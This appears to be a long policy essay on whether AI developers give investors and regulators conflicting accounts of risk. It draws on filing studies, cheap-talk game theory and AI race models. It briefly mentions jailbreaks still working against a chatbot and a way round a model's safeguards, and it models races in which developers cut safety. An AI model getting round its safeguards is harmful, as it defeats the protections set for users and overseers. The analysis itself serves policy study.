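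Investors are nonetheless filing more AI-related securities class actions. Cornerstone Research counted 16 in 2025, 7 percent more than in 2024. Its percentages imply 15 suits in 2024 and 7 in 2023, so nearly all of the increase since 2023 came in 2024, and the numbers are still small. These are also counts of filings, and many of the suits will fail, as the Tesla suit did. Investors filed all 16 of the 2025 suits before SB 53 took effect, so they had none of the reports it requires.

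## What studies of many companies' filings show

Cruise, Tesla and the other companies examined so far drew attention because something went wrong or because someone got hold of the documents, so they are a poor guide to how often companies give investors and others different accounts. Several research teams have studied many companies' filings, mostly to check whether companies warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. The studies that compare what the same companies told regulators and investors are older and concern fuel and imports.

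### AI incidents and the warnings before them

Allmendinger and colleagues studied 9,001 AI incidents, including the Gemini and Turkish news incidents that they compared with Alphabet's filings. They covered January 2016 to September 2026 and took the incidents from three public databases, which rely heavily on news reports. They also collected 18,229 securities filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI system in at least one incident.

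The researchers sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 risk types, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities, and false or misleading information. The types come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 74 earlier lists of AI risks. A company counts as having warned of an incident if its risk factors had already linked AI to that type of harm. The researchers didn't require a closer match, because a company writing in advance can name only the kind of harm that may occur.

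Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, did most of the coding. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Opus scored 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages from filings. The two models scored between 0.88 and 0.90 against each other on risk type. The comparison with the human coder is better evidence, because two models from one developer may make the same mistakes, but 100 items is a small sample for 24 categories.

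Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a company registered with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had filings both before and after the event. In 950 of these cases, about half, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. In 845 cases, it disclosed the risk both times. It added the disclosure after the incident in 99 cases and dropped it in seven.

Companies disclosed the relevant type of harm in 67 percent of cases of system failure, where AI breaks down, makes errors or is compromised by an attack. They did so in only 4 of 169 cases (2 percent) of harm to society, which includes disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power.

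Companies that list many risks will match more incidents by luck, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year and repeated this 1,000 times. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of 54 percent of system failures and 29 percent of harms to society. They actually warned of 62 percent of system failures, only slightly more than chance, and 1 percent of harms to society, far below chance.

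Disclosure has improved quickly. Companies failed to disclose the risk type in 68 percent of incidents in 2022 and 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But they do not seem to have learned from their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases of a company beginning to disclose a type of AI risk, and only 6 percent came within a year after the company had an incident of that type. About 94 percent came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Companies started warning about AI when everyone else did, much as they had started warning about cyberattacks whether or not they were especially exposed. An AI warning in a filing is therefore weak evidence about the company that wrote it.

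Companies also rarely updated their warnings after an incident. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1 percent, led a company to revise its risk factors to name the technology, product or harm involved. In 33 cases the company reported the incident itself.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, reached a similar figure by a different method. They fixed their analysis plan in advance, matched 307 incidents to 21 companies listed in the United States, and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident. The filings specifically mentioned four incidents, or 1.3 percent, and referred to three more only through a legal consequence. In 278 cases the filings contained general language about AI risk, but that language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84. The two studies are not fully independent, because both use the AI Incident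 Database and the same few large technology companies dominate both samples.

The incidents that companies disclosed to investors mostly involved a financial loss or a court case. They included a reported loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and one of about $478 million connected with General Motors' Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla found no tendency for companies to disclose more about more severe incidents, but with only seven cases they were unlikely to detect one. Companies made no substantive disclosure about roughly 95 percent of the 42 most severe incidents in the sample.

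### Why a missing warning is not a contradiction

These studies compare a company's statement with an event, so they can't show whether the company contradicted itself. A company that never told investors about disinformation may never have told anyone else about it either, or it may have discussed the harm openly on its website and left it out of a filing because the law didn't require it there. Allmendinger and colleagues do not treat a missing risk type as a breach of the law.

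Tesla is the clearest example of the difference between what a company tells investors and what it tells the public. It had warned investors of the relevant risk before 93 percent of its incidents, compared with 44 percent at Alphabet and 41 percent at Meta, because its risk factors had long described crashes involving its driver-assistance features. By this measure it has the best record of the large companies. But a California judge found the name of its software, "Full Self-Driving", unambiguously false. Tesla's advertising conflicted with its warnings to investors, and the study did not examine advertising.

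The researchers come closest to comparing audiences in a remark about Alphabet, which promised in its public AI principles that its AI should "be socially beneficial". Alphabet had disclosed the relevant risk to investors in advance for 66 percent of its system failures but for none of its harms to society. In these documents, Alphabet told the public about benefits to society and investors about risks to the company, but told neither how AI might harm society.

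The headline figures also depend on how finely the researchers divided the risks. They repeated the match twice, once using the catalogue's seven broad domains and once giving a company credit if it had disclosed any AI harm at all.

| What counts as a match | Incidents never covered | System failures never covered | Harms to society never covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same risk type (24 types) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
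| Same broad domain (7 domains) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Under the seven domains, a company that warns of inaccurate chatbot answers also counts as warning of damage to the whole supply of information. That seems too generous, and the researchers have good reason to prefer the 24 types. But the 2 percent figure for harms to society depends heavily on that choice. The finding that companies cover these harms less often than system failures is more reliable, because it holds however the categories are drawn.

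In a check of 94 covered incidents, two models each judged that the company's warning described the harm that occurred in 89 of them. But nearly half of those warnings were about the company's AI in general. If the researchers had required a warning about the particular system, well over half of the incidents would have counted as undisclosed.

The study also leaves out the developers critics accuse most often, because they were private. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic and X were also among the private companies with the most incidents. Anthropic and SpaceX have since gone public, so a repeat of the study in a few years could include them.

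### How many companies mention AI risk at all

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American public companies for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4 percent in reports for 2020 to 43 percent in reports for 2024. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found only 2 that had nothing to do with AI, but the search could have missed warnings that used other words.

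More companies warned about AI than described it as part of their business. For 2024, 26 percent of companies mentioned it only as a risk and 7 percent only in the description of their business. The researchers suggest that the gap may reflect the SEC's campaign against "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI. Lawyers' habit of listing too many risks would also widen the gap.

The researchers then read 444 sentences from 50 companies. Most were about new laws, lawsuits and competition. The ten largest technology companies tended to blame harms to society on other people's misuse and seldom on their own systems. No company mentioned AI with dangerous capabilities, job losses caused by AI, or AI's effect on the environment. The sample was small, but it included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, all of which build advanced models. Anthropic's warning about existential risk was therefore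 unusual even among developers, although it came almost two years later, when the subject was harder to avoid.

The pattern also appears in British filings. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to read the annual reports of British companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk grew about fifteen-fold between 2020 and 2025. Only about a tenth of the reports that mentioned AI risk said anything substantive about it, and that proportion barely changed as mentions increased. Companies reported almost no harm that had already happened. Those on the London Stock Exchange's main market disclosed AI risk at nine times the rate of those on its junior market, AIM.

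A company might discuss AI risk in its ethics principles or sustainability report instead of its securities filings. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched all of these. They collected 539 documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900, including an annual report from every company. A language model coded the passages against the same 24 risk types, and people checked the result for every company and risk. The researchers also asked the companies for corrections, but only 16 replied.

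Even with this broader search, 32 percent of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 62 percent acknowledged none, plus or minus eight points. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged that AI may discriminate and two acknowledged the risk of misalignment.

The researchers compared this with a survey of 272 experts on AI risk. The risks that experts considered most severe were not the ones that companies mentioned most. The correlation was slightly negative, at –0.16, but the uncertainty ran from –0.54 to 0.28, so there may be no relationship. Experts put the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, and the danger of developers racing each other, among the five most severe risks, but none of the 100 largest companies mentioned either. Expert forecasts about new technology are often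 wrong, and a company may sincerely disagree with them. But several of these companies are racing to develop AI, so it is harder to see how all 100 could have considered the risk of a race and had nothing to say about it.

Saeri and colleagues sampled only companies with traded shares, which left out OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They gathered most of the documents in January and February 2026, before the year's large share sales. They checked only whether a company had acknowledged a risk somewhere in its documents, so a developer that discussed misalignment in its AI principles but not in its annual report would count the same as one that discussed it in both. The researchers have published their data, so someone could separate the documents by audience and look for differences within each company.

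### The same companies before regulators and investors

Economists began looking for this kind of difference in trade disputes, long before AI was a concern. The US International Trade Commission can recommend protection for an industry that imports have injured, and it judges the injury partly from the companies' accounts. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, asked whether managers made their profits look lower while the commission was investigating.

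Jones studied accruals, accounting entries that make a company's profit differ from the cash it received, such as an estimate of how many customers will fail to pay. Managers have some freedom in setting them. Jones estimated the accruals each company would normally record given its sales and equipment, and treated the rest as the managers' choice. That remainder lowered reported profits during the investigations, which supports the suspicion. The method's weakness is that the remainder also contains anything else the estimate missed. For example, a company that really is losing to imports may have honest reasons to write down unsold stock.

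Later work on Europe makes the innocent explanation less likely. The European Union imposes tariffs on goods that foreign companies sell too cheaply, and it too examines the accounts of the companies that complain. The accounting professor Michael Welker described preliminary results in an interview, QSB Insight's *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*. He said that reported profits were higher than expected by about 1 percent of assets in the years before the alleged injury, and lower than expected by about the same amount during it. A company that really earned 5 percent on its assets throughout would seem to fall from 6 percent to 4, a drop of a third. The published study, *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe* (Godsell, Welker and Zhang, 2017), found that the distortion was larger when the accounts directly affected the size of the tariff.

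The distortion was also smaller among companies that were raising money from shareholders or lenders at the time, and Welker said it was stronger in private companies than in public ones. Trade authorities and investors read the same accounts, so a company that looks financially weak to the authorities also looks weak to investors, and it has to trade one audience's favour against the other's. AI developers seldom face that trade-off because they write separate documents for each audience.

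The study closest to AI developers' situation is *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?* (Coleman, 2017), which compares what companies told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about a proposed fuel rule with what they told investors in their annual reports for the same period. It opens with two statements from 1970. Lee Iacocca, Ford's president, warned that the Clean Air Act "could prevent continued production of automobiles", while Ford told shareholders in its annual report, "We have no doubt that our industry will continue to grow".

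The rule in Coleman's study makes oil companies blend renewable fuels such as ethanol into what they sell. The EPA sets the amounts each year, which gave Coleman repeated statements by the same companies on the same subject. Between 2010 and 2013, 36 public companies sent the EPA 56 comments. Sixteen of the companies, most of them in the oil business, opposed higher ethanol requirements, and 20 supported them.

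The rule's opponents told the EPA of about three ways it would harm them in each year's comments, but told investors of fewer than one on average, according to Coleman's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Two Audiences, Two Stories* (2015). One oil company warned the EPA of "severe economic harm", while its parent company told investors only that rules of this kind were creating a strong market for biofuels, which it also produced. The companies that expected to profit from the rule were more consistent, giving both audiences a cautiously hopeful account.

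Part of this gap would exist even if every company were honest. A comment to the EPA is about one rule, while an annual report covers everything that might affect a company, and a cost that takes up three paragraphs in a comment may be trivial beside the price of oil. Counting harms also ignores how serious they are. But differences in length and purpose don't explain why some companies told the EPA that the rule was infeasible and boasted to investors that they were ready to meet even its more ambitious future targets.

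Coleman's comparison can't establish which of the two accounts was false. He thinks the companies may have exaggerated to the EPA, since nobody punishes them for that, while investors can sue. But his own history of the rule gives the oil companies some support. The law required 500 million gallons of fuel from woody and other inedible plant material in 2012, and producers made none. In 2013 the EPA came close to admitting that the law's target of 18.15 billion gallons of renewable fuel for the following year was impossible, when it proposed requiring about 15.2 billion instead. An oil company could have believed that the rule was unworkable as written but that the EPA would never enforce it that way, which would have given it a reason to warn the EPA but not its shareholders.

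The same doubt applies to an AI developer that tells legislators a bill would cripple it and tells investors that regulation is manageable. It may be lying to the legislators, or it may expect its lobbying to succeed. Coleman's study suggests looking for conflicting statements among developers that oppose a bill, since the companies that liked the fuel rule had little reason to give regulators and investors different accounts.

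### ControlAI's list of inconsistent statements

*Artificial Guarantees* is the best-known collection of inconsistent statements by AI companies. It was compiled by ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The list, which ControlAI dates to January 2025, has four entries about Anthropic and five about OpenAI, but one of the OpenAI entries appears twice.

| Company | What it or its leader said | What ControlAI sets against it | Kind of mismatch |
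| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years | Lobbying against enforcement of safety standards in California | Public statement and lobbying |
| Anthropic | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | Lobbying for fines only after a catastrophe | Public statement and lobbying |
| Anthropic | Governments should create testing and auditing regimes | Lobbying against California's proposals for both | Public statement and lobbying |
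| OpenAI | It understands the need for regulation | Lobbying the EU to reduce its rules | Public statement and lobbying |
| Anthropic | It would not advance the state of the art | Releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet as better than its rivals | Promise and later conduct |
| OpenAI | It is a non-profit so that it can answer to humanity | Altman telling shareholders it might become a for-profit company | Change of plan |
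| OpenAI | AI going badly would mean "lights out for all of us" | Altman saying his worst fear is the effect on industry | Change of view |
| OpenAI | The same remark | Altman saying AGI will "change the world much less than we think" | Change of view |

Four of the eight entries compare statements to two audiences, and the other four record a company or its chief executive changing course. Altman may not have changed his mind between his last two remarks, because "lights out" described what would happen if things went badly and the later forecast described what he thought likely. Only one entry involves investors, and none uses a securities filing.

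The four entries about lobbying cover only two disputes. The three on Anthropic appear to concern the same California bill, SB 1047, and ControlAI does not mention that Amodei cautiously favoured the bill after legislators amended it. It is also consistent to support tests in general and oppose one bill that requires them. The entry about fines is the strongest. Penalties that begin after a disaster are an odd remedy if a company takes extinction seriously, because nobody would be left to collect them. Anthropic could reply that the prospect of a fine discourages smaller disasters, but that doesn't address extinction.

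ControlAI doesn't say how it chose the entries or how many statements it examined. Companies whose leaders speak in public every week will produce eight pairs of statements that seem to conflict in a few years even if they are fairly honest, so the list can't be used to estimate how often they mislead people. It is more useful as a set of leads, each of which would need checking against the original statement, its date and its audience.

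ControlAI has since made a different accusation in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, its response to the June 2026 essays. It says Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly use vague language about risks and benefits to "curry favor with multiple opposing audiences" without committing themselves to anything. If so, collecting contradictions will miss much of the problem, because statements that vague seldom contradict each other.

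## When speaking to two audiences makes a claim believable

In the 1980s, economists worked out why a speaker might stay vague in front of audiences with opposite interests, as ControlAI accuses AI companies of doing. They also worked out when having to address both audiences at once would instead push the speaker towards honesty.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes cheap talk, which means statements that don't in themselves leave the speaker worse off, whether true or false. The paper also assumes that these statements don't bind the speaker and that listeners can't verify them. Much of what a developer says about an unreleased model is like this until an outside evaluator or a court examines it. Cheap talk can still be informative if speaker and listener want the same thing. A passenger gains nothing by giving a taxi driver the wrong address, so the driver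 can believe the passenger. But a company wants the best possible credit rating whether or not it deserves one, so a rating agency learns nothing from the company's word that its finances are sound.

### How a second listener changes what people can believe

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker knows which of two states of the world is true, and two listeners do not. Each listener wants to choose the action that fits the true state. In state 1, the speaker gets v₁ more from the first listener, and w₁ more from the second, if that listener believes the truth rather than the opposite. The corresponding amounts in state 2 are v₂ and w₂. Any of the four can be negative, in which case the speaker would gain by lying to that listener in that state.

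In a private conversation, a listener can believe the speaker only if, in both states, the speaker does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. For the first listener, this means v₁ and v₂ must be at least zero, and for the second, w₁ and w₂ must be. A speaker who addresses both listeners together has to give them the same message, so they can believe it if v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ are each at least zero.

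A speaker who would be honest with each listener in private will also be honest in public. A speaker who would lie to each of them in private may also be honest in public, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. For example, a company wants to look prosperous to a rating agency and poor to a union seeking higher wages. Neither could trust what the company told it in private, but both may be able to trust a statement they hear together, because a lie that helps the company with one costs it money with the other.

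A second listener can also keep a speaker from being honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. People who write letters of recommendation may be less frank if the candidate will read them, and heads of state who negotiate in public may only posture. In Farrell and Gibbons's example, a company would be honest with investors in private but would always try to scare a rival out of its market. If the investors matter more to the company, the rival can learn something from its public statements. If the rival matters more, investors cannot believe those statements either.

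Some speakers prefer to reveal nothing. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will stay if she thinks she has a fair chance and leave if she learns she has none. The boss keeps both by not revealing who will get the job. An AI developer is in a similar position if investors will pay for the possibility of a transformative product and officials will delay regulation as long as the danger is uncertain. That would explain the vagueness ControlAI objects to, although cautious lawyers and real uncertainty would also produce it.

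Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the theory in laboratory games and found some support for it. Speakers passed on more information in games where the theory allows honest communication, and adding a second listener changed communication between the speaker and the first. But the result that private honesty guarantees public honesty does not always hold. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, gave the speaker three possible types instead of two and found cases in which listeners could believe the speaker in private but not in public. This limit probably applies to developers, since they have more than two grades of capability.

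Companies also communicate through their financing contracts. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) models a company whose financing contract is visible to both investors and a competitor, and whose profit depends on how the competitor reacts to it. In the model, the reasonable outcomes are those that maximise the company's expected profit before financing costs, averaged over the good and bad news it might have. Investors should therefore expect to learn less from a company's financing when revealing what it knows would help its competitors.

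A financing contract is a costly signal because the company has to honour it, and so is a commitment to buy computing power. The commitments in Anthropic's prospectus are harder to fake than an essay about powerful AI, and OpenAI can read them too. They show that Anthropic expects enormous demand, though it could be wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer knows whether its models are highly capable, but investors and regulators do not. If investors think the models are highly capable, the developer gains 10 if they are right and only 5 if they are wrong, perhaps because a weaker developer's products will soon disappoint. If regulators think so, either kind of developer loses 7 through testing, reporting and delay. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

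A developer speaking only to investors will claim high capability whether its capability is high or not, because the claim gains the capable kind 10 and the weaker kind 5. A developer speaking only to regulators will deny high capability either way, to avoid the regulation cost of 7, so neither audience learns anything. If the developer has to make a single public statement, claiming high capability leaves the capable kind with 10 − 7 = 3 and the weaker kind with 5 − 7 = −2. Only the capable developer makes the claim, so both audiences can believe it. This is called mutual discipline, and it works here because the cost of regulation lies between 5 and 10.

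| Cost of regulation | Capable developer's gain from claiming | Weaker developer's gain from claiming | Who makes the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | Both |
| 7 | 3 | −2 | Only the capable one |
| 12 | −2 | −7 | Neither |
| −2, because the rules help the developer | 12 | 7 | Both |

A weaker developer can boast without much risk if complying with regulation costs little, but if it costs a great deal, even a developer with something important to report keeps quiet.

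In practice, developers write separate documents for investors and regulators. Suppose a developer can tell investors that its models are highly capable and tell regulators that they are not, but expects to lose K by doing so. K depends on the chance that someone notices the mismatch and the size of the fine, lawsuit or loss of trust that would follow. The capable developer expects 10 − K from giving the two audiences different accounts and 3 from telling both the truth, so it will give different accounts if K is below 7. The weaker developer expects 5 − K from giving different accounts and zero from claiming nothing, so it will give different accounts only if K is below 5.

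| Expected penalty K | Capable developer | Weaker developer | What a mismatch reveals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Mismatches (6 against 3) | Mismatches (1 against 0) | Nothing about capability |
| 6 | Mismatches (4 against 3) | Claims nothing (−1 against 0) | The developer is capable and has misled the regulator |
| 8 | Claims capability to both (2 against 3) | Claims nothing (−3 against 0) | Probably a mistake, or a developer with other incentives |

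When the penalty K is between 5 and 7, a boast in an investor document is true even if the safety report makes only a modest statement. A reader who saw both might wrongly suspect the boast. Investors can rely on what developers tell them, but regulators who read only their own documents get the same modest statement from every developer. When K is above 7, the two documents are as informative as one public statement.

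The example assumes that readers take words at face value. They are right to do so when there is one public statement and regulation costs 7, because the claims are then true, but not when K is below 5. Investors who realised that every developer was boasting would ignore the boasts, and the gains of 10 and 5 would disappear. Regulators could also undo the result in the middle range by reading the investor documents. If K is 6 and the regulator works out that only capable developers make mismatched statements, it will impose the cost of 7 anyway. The developer is left with 10 − 7 − 6 = −3 and would have done better to be honest.

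The example also applies one penalty to every mismatch, but the law punishes the two lies very differently. A weaker developer whose statements don't match has lied to investors, and a capable one has lied to the regulator. A company that lies in a prospectus could owe its buyers billions of dollars, while California's fine stops at $1 million per violation. If these penalties were all that mattered, weaker developers would tend to be honest with investors, and capable ones would be tempted to understate their models to the state. A real contradiction between a prospectus that describes a powerful model and a safety report that describes a weaker one would then be a reason to doubt the safety report. This doesn't extend to earnings calls and interviews, where the legal risk is much lower.

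### Confidential reports and convenient warnings

A single public statement makes the developer honest only because investors and regulators both hear it. Confidential reports, such as California's quarterly risk summaries, let the developer speak to regulators privately again. Officials can still compare the report with the prospectus, but if nobody else can, a mismatch is less likely to come to light, and K is probably lower.

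*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends that developers report early signs of dangerous capabilities to government AI safety institutes, which would protect the information according to the risk. There is a good argument for this secrecy, since wider disclosure could help dangerous capabilities spread or make developers race each other. Farrell and Gibbons's idea of subversion supports it if the developer would be honest with the institute in private. A developer probably would be honest about an attempt to steal its model, since both would want to stop the thief. The idea does not support secrecy in the worked example, where a developer has reason to understate its models' capabilities to the regulator whether or not anyone else is listening. Confidential reporting is therefore least trustworthy on whether a model has crossed a threshold that brings expensive duties.

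Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a listener should infer when someone says in private what he could have said in public. OpenAI's 2022 paper to European officials about GPT-3 is an example. A company may choose privacy to protect trade secrets or to avoid having others check its argument, so officials have reason to ask whether it would publish the same paper.

Warnings of danger are weak evidence when the resulting rules would favour the speaker, as the last row of the first table illustrates. If David Sacks is right that strict rules would hurt startups much more than Anthropic, a company with unremarkable models would have as much reason to issue the warnings as one with dangerous models. The political hostility that Anthropic reported to investors makes its warnings more informative, provided that a developer with weaker models would not have thought them worth that hostility. Legislators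 should discount the same warning more when considering a licence that the speaker could easily obtain than when considering a rule that would delay the speaker's own products.

### How boasts to investors affect rivals

Competitors read prospectuses too, and a company may want them to. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons for a company to disclose its research progress, such as showing strength and commitment or persuading cautious competitors to give up. A boast that made rivals give up could make a race safer, but formal models of technology races suggest that boasting can also make a race less safe, depending mainly on who is boasting and how close the race is.

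The simplest of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures how much teams hate losing. A disaster is worth zero to everyone.

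Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e.

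This formula can be applied to inflated claims, although Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams know each other's true capabilities. If the lead is 0.4 and e is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. Suppose the follower exaggerates its progress to raise money, and the leader comes to believe that its lead is only 0.2. The leader will then cut its safety level to 0.25, which raises the chance of a disaster from 50 to 75 percent. Exaggeration by the leader would lower the risk, since a follower that thought itself hopelessly behind would be less tempted to neglect safety, and the leader could be more cautious. Boasts by companies trying to catch up are therefore more dangerous than boasts by the leader. Rivals can test a product on sale, so they would be hard to fool about it, but they would be much easier to fool about an unreleased model.

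Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the model and found that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut corners when they learn they are close. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

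Emery-Xu and colleagues' best historical example is the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boast in October 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4, when it had 40 itself. Khrushchev later acknowledged he had been bluffing. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so the bluff cannot be the only reason for the build-up. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

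In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played an AI race game in pairs. In each round a player could advance one step safely, or one and a half steps unsafely, which added to the risk of a setback after winning. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe option after seeing their opponent do so. Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, but it was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The players were reacting to real moves, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly people would react to a mere claim.

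Boasts might also spoil an agreement to slow down. Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to pace AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies would do this without government intervention. In the model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits if the leading company gets ahead of that research. They race if the risk is low. If the risk is high enough, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

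In this model, a company always benefits when its rival slows down, even if it intends to keep racing. Nonbinding public support for pacing therefore doesn't show whether a company is sincere, because an opportunist would offer it too.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide their progress for a while before releasing a model. A company can use the delay to build up a lead, so at intermediate levels of risk pacing survives only if the delay is short. The agreement holds because each company keeps to the slow pace as long as everything it sees of its rival is consistent with pacing, and races otherwise. The model doesn't include false claims, but a company that boasted to investors about a powerful internal model might appear to have broken the agreement, and its rival might start racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR report on internal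 progress, which would also help expose an empty boast.

Whether rivals believe a claim depends on trust as well as information. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each suspect the other will never stop racing. If the suspicion is strong, both race in every equilibrium until disaster strikes. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a company that can quickly tell when its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. Statements meant to reassure investors can strengthen a rival's suspicion. Anthropic's offer to slow down alongside its rivals is compatible with telling investors in its prospectus that it needs the best frontier models to succeed, but a rival deciding whether to trust the offer would have reason to take the prospectus seriously.

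### How governments may react

Governments may care more than companies about who wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind waits to catch up before using a risky technology if the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the state isn't very capable. If hostility is intense, it may not wait. An exaggerated claim by a company in the leading country could therefore do more harm in a bitter rivalry than in a mild one.

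Confident predictions may be as harmful as inflated claims about current models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that must either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence might encourage a front-runner to race, while uncertainty leaves neither side sure of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable.

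Companies have commercial reasons to sound certain. Officials in Beijing and Washington could read OpenAI's forecast of automated research by March 2028 as easily as investors could. They may discount it because they have their own analysts, but the US Air Force also had analysts when it overestimated Soviet missile strength in 1957.

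## How to test for a contradiction, and rules that would expose one

A rival, investor or official who notices that a developer has given two audiences different accounts first has to work out whether both accounts are about the same thing. Asking these questions in order can settle most cases.

1. Do both statements concern the same model or product?
2. Did the company make them at about the same time, with no important change in between?
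3. Do the key words mean the same thing in both?
4. Do they cover the same period, such as this year's models or the next decade's?
5. Do they concern the same risk, to shareholders or to the public?
6. Is each one an assertion of fact, a forecast or a legal precaution?
7. If they still conflict, which one harmed the company with the audience that heard it, and which carried the heavier penalty for a lie?

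Suppose a developer tells investors that its coding agent does a week of engineering work on its own, and in the same month tells a state office that its model cannot work autonomously for long. The first statement may be about the product on sale and the second about an unreleased successor. Even if both are about the same model, they may rely on different success rates. The company might base its claim to investors on the agent finishing half of the tasks that take an engineer 40 hours, while its safety rules define a model as autonomous only if it finishes 90% of them. Both statements would then be true, and the company's fault would be leaving out the success rate. If both statements were about the same model and used the same success rate, they would conflict, because both describe what the model can do now.

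The last question helps a reader decide which statement to doubt. Neither statement hurt the company with the audience it was written for, so neither deserves extra trust. If the boast was in a prospectus, the safety report deserves more suspicion, because a false safety report carries a much smaller penalty than a false prospectus.

A lawyer can make almost any two statements compatible by finding a fine enough distinction. To be useful, the test must accept only distinctions that the company drew at the time or that an ordinary reader would have understood. Tesla's defence that a sentence on its website described future plans fails because the sentence was in the present tense. OpenAI's claim that it had always meant to tie one of its safeguards to autonomy is somewhat stronger, because an outside critic had called the wording confusing ten months earlier.

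### The cases side by side

| Company | Statements compared | What decides it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Gemini helps with writing and learning; AI may produce harmful output | Sales description and legal precaution | Compatible |
| OpenAI | GPT-3 is not high-risk (2022); the most powerful models need licences (2023) | Different models and dates | Compatible |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT can refuse dangerous requests; jailbreaks still work | Same product, same month | One audience heard less |
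| OpenAI | It knows how to build AGI; AGI means $100 billion in profit | Different meanings | Compatible |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex works autonomously for days; no evidence of long-range autonomy | Same model and day, but no threshold for the term | Outsiders can't tell |
| OpenAI | Business risks, to investors; High cybersecurity risk, to the public | Outsiders have only press summaries of the investor document | Outsiders can't tell |
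| Anthropic | Advanced AI may pose existential risks; current risk is "low" | Different models and periods | Compatible |
| Anthropic | "Concerns have been raised"; its chief executive puts the odds at 10 to 25 percent | Same risk, different strength | One audience heard less |
| Anthropic | It "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research; Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it | Forecast and assertion, with a threshold the company sets | Outsiders can't tell |
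| Anthropic | Mythos is too dangerous to release; the flaws found through Fable were minor | Ability at scale, and one way round the safeguards | Compatible |
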